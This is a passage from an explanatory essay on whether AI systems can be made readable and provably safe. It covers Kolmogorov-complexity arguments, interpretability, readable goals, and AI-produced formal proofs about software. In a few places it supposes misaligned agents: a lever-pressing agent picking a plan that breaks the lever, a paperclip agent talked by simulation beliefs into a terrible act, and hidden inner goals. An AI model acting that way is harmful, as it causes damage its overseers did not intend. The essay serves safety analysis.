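where c is a constant. Suppose the code and random choices take a million bits and the data take a trillion bits after compression. The model's complexity can then be anything up to about a trillion bits, and almost all of that allowance comes from the data. A trained model can therefore get past the limit on its training code, because what it took from the data now counts towards its own length.

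But the theorem requires a model to be complex only if it learns *every* sequence up to some high complexity, and an ordinary language model learns far fewer. For example, a model that always outputs its single best guess based on only the last million symbols can't learn the sequence 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on, run together without the commas, even though a few lines of code generate it. Once the runs of 0s are longer than a million, the model's input before each 1 is all 0s, so it can't predict when the 1 will come. Such a model can learn, in Legg's sense, only sequences that eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many windows of a million symbols.

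This argument doesn't apply to a model that keeps notes outside its context window, but nobody has shown that such a model learns every sequence of even moderate complexity. So the theorem gives no useful minimum for the complexity of today's models. Byrnes's tyre example illustrates a simpler reason to expect them to be complex, which is that the world contains a lot of facts and no short program generates them all.

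Legg's theorem doesn't imply that AI will inevitably become harder to interpret as it gets better, although a commenter on Byrnes's question went further than Wyeth and drew that conclusion. The theorem is about length, which doesn't determine how easy something is to understand. An encyclopaedia has a very high Kolmogorov complexity, but anyone can look up a topic in it. Nobody knows whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts, even though it has only twelve rules.

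### Whether the matrices are to blame

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they learn about, and that this has little to do with matrices. Any model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent an understanding of nearly everything people write about, so it would be hard to read at first whatever its components were. The known alternatives also look harder to inspect, according to the same piece. Anyone can look up any number in a matrix at any moment, but brain-like systems, for example, send signals at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in a network of physical artificial neurons could be a major task.

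By 2023, researchers had made some progress in interpreting neural networks. They had found individual artificial neurons that respond to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving agent by changing a single internal value. But 1a3orn acknowledged that the vast majority of the weights in larger models remained unexplained. 1a3orn compared the situation to astronomy in 1600, when Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions might have looked hopeless, shortly before Kepler found simple laws in them.

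The size of the subject explains why a model must contain a lot, but not why its contents should be so poorly organised. An encyclopaedia covers much of the same material with headings and an index. Someone replied to 1a3orn that if researchers can translate a network into readable concepts, a readable version of the same system must exist, so it makes sense to wish people had built that version directly. The same person conceded that training works better when nobody knows in advance what the finished algorithm should look like. This is normally the case in AI, so the readable version may exist without anyone having a practical way to write it without training a network first.

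### A readable goal and an unreadable world model

Designers might accept that an AI's knowledge will be unreadable and still insist on a readable goal and decision rule. AIXI's equation keeps these parts separate. The mixture ξ contains all its beliefs, while the reward total and the alternating maxima and sums specify how it acts on them. We could change the discount on later rewards without changing any of the hypotheses in ξ.

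Programmers wrote the rules of chess and the search procedure in Stockfish by hand, and only its evaluation of positions comes from a trained network. Nobody has to wonder whether it has a hidden goal other than winning. However, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, so Stockfish doesn't have to learn how its environment works or what counts as checkmate.

An agent in the physical world has to learn such things, and its goal must refer to what it has learned. Suppose the goal is to press a lever as often as possible without breaking it, and the agent's learned idea of a broken lever agrees with ours for 999 plans in 1,000. If the agent compares a million plans, it misjudges about 1,000 of them. Some of these may break the lever when the agent predicts they won't, and if one of them also allows the most presses, the agent will choose it. Its choice can therefore be wrong even though its judgement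 of a randomly chosen plan is 99.9 per cent reliable. The goal is easy to read, but what the agent counts as breaking the lever depends on what it has learned.

Strange beliefs can also turn a harmless goal into harmful actions. Much as in the malign-prior argument, an agent that wants paperclips might become convinced that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make a trillion paperclips if it does something terrible. Reading the agent's goal would not reveal this risk.

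A readable outer program can also hand control to an unreadable one. AIXItl's rule for selecting a candidate program is clear, but that program may use any method to choose its actions. This resembles the inner optimisation that Wyeth worries about, although AIXItl is not trained.

Training gives a language model its goals and its knowledge in the same weights, and no line of code separates them. Some researchers hope to find a part of a trained network that works like AIXI's reward total and replace it with a goal they have written. They would still have to write that goal in terms of the network's own concepts, so the problem with the broken lever would return.

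### Knowledge in a known format

A system can also store a lot of knowledge in a format that people understand. Naive Bayes, a simple method that early spam filters used, stores how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail. A filter may do this for 100,000 words. If "lottery" appears in 5 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of other messages, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 50. A user who wants to know why the filter blocked a message can look up its words and see how much each one contributed.

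Treating each word separately makes the method readable but also limits it, since "This is not a lottery" gets the same factor of 50. A context tree does account for order, and each of its counts still has an exact meaning, such as "after these 20 bits, a 1 followed 37 times out of 50". But knowing what a million counts mean isn't enough to predict what a planner will do after consulting them thousands of times.

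Some researchers think any system with a fixed, understood structure will either achieve nothing impressive with a realistic amount of computing power or work in ways its builders don't really understand. They compare knowing the structure to knowing a universe's starting state and physical laws, which isn't the same as understanding the life that evolves there. The comparison is fair for many systems, but it's only an argument by analogy, and partial understanding can still be useful. If people understood the format in which a system stores information, they could find and correct what it has stored about tyres, for example, even if they couldn't foresee everything it would do.

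*Transparency and AGI safety* describes a scenario in which people can read all of a network's knowledge directly from its weights. They could then monitor what the system is learning. If a system for running a paperclip factory began to learn about biological weapons, they could shut it down before it learned enough to be dangerous. The essay calls this degree of transparency a very strong aspiration.

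### Proofs about ordinary software

Another reply to the sceptics draws on computer security. People who want a secure program usually restrict how they build it from the start, because proving anything about an arbitrary program afterwards can be extremely hard. One commenter on Byrnes's question gave the Collatz problem as an example. Its rule, applied repeatedly, halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Nobody has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and any messy program could contain such a loop.

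Another commenter replied that computers have checked every starting number up to 2^71, which covers every number that fits in 64 bits. A loop that starts from a 64-bit number will therefore reach 1, provided it can store the larger numbers it produces along the way, even though the problem is still open when the starting number has no limit.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that proofs with such limits can now be produced on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, had previously taken experts years. The proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years.

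The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Each test became a statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers put in the code). Claude proved 239 such statements in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, so no amount of testing could establish these statements.

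The proofs are far too long for people to read. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published specification.

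Nobody has to understand how Claude found these proofs, because the core of the proof checker Rocq verifies every step. Levin search is reliable for the same reason, since its check on an answer doesn't depend on which program produced it. In this project, people used an AI whose workings are hard to read to better understand programs they had written.

The result also weakens the rule about restricting how a program is built. Most of these libraries' programmers had written ordinary code without planning for proofs, and Claude later proved things about it, though it sometimes had to fix the code first. But people had organised this code into functions and data structures, so the result doesn't show that similar methods would work on the learned content of a neural network.

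In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proofs about crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. One proven property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the checker Lean, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which define the security properties and the processor's behaviour.

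### From memory errors to behaviour in the world

A proof is only as reliable as those trusted lines. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a checked proof covers only its model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. The proofs about the 123 libraries assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

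Good behaviour in the world is much harder to specify. A memory error has an exact definition in terms of the machine's own state, and a checker can identify the instruction that causes it, but whether an AI's advice harms someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. We can prove that the lever machine never outputs HAMMER from its program alone. Proving that it never breaks the lever also requires true axioms about levers, and proving that it never harms anyone would require true axioms about people.

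*Transparency and AGI safety* argues that verification is difficult because it requires a description of all possible inputs, which seems hard to give for future systems with enormous numbers of them. The library proofs suggest that the number of inputs alone isn't the obstacle, since "any input under 64 MB" is a complete description. It's harder to say which outputs are acceptable for each input. The essay is more persuasive about behaviour that emerges during training. Nobody wrote this behaviour into the specification, so formal arguments from the specification alone can't explain it.

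Someone could use the same methods on the program that runs a language model. A proof might show that the program's matrix multiplications never write outside their memory, whatever the weights are. It would apply equally to a helpful model and a malicious one, because it wouldn't depend on what either had learned.

A short, understood algorithm makes a learning system easier to inspect mainly when the property we care about belongs to the algorithm. If the property depends on what the system has learned, we need to inspect that too, and a short algorithm doesn't guarantee that we can.

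### The designs compared

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the universal problem solvers and to a trained neural network with fixed weights, such as a language model.

| Design | Next output or action | Result | Limit on time or errors | Property that holds on all inputs | Future code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | Run a copy | A valid answer, if one exists | Fewer than 4 × 2^l(p) × t steps, for any solver p that takes t steps | It prints only answers that pass the check | Stays the same |
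| AIXI | No program can predict it after every history | The highest expected reward according to its prior, which may be badly wrong | Its errors about its own future reward shrink to zero, at no known rate | It always takes an action that its equation ranks highest | Stays the same |
| AIXItl | Run a copy, in principle | The highest provable estimate of reward within its limits | About t × 2^l steps per cycle, after a long proof search | It follows only candidates that provably never overestimate | Stays the same, but different candidates may take control |
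| Gödel machine | Run a copy with the same inputs | If its axioms are true, its first rewrite is better than waiting, but it may never make one | Roughly t / P steps to find a proof technique with probability P that takes t steps | The original software never rewrites itself without a proof | Any program that passes the proof test, and after that possibly any program at all |
| Trained neural network | Run a copy with the same input, settings and random numbers | Test results on similar tasks are the main guide | A predictable amount of work per word, but no general limit on errors | We can prove properties of the code that runs it, but rarely of what it has learned | Stays the same until someone retrains it, though it may write other programs |
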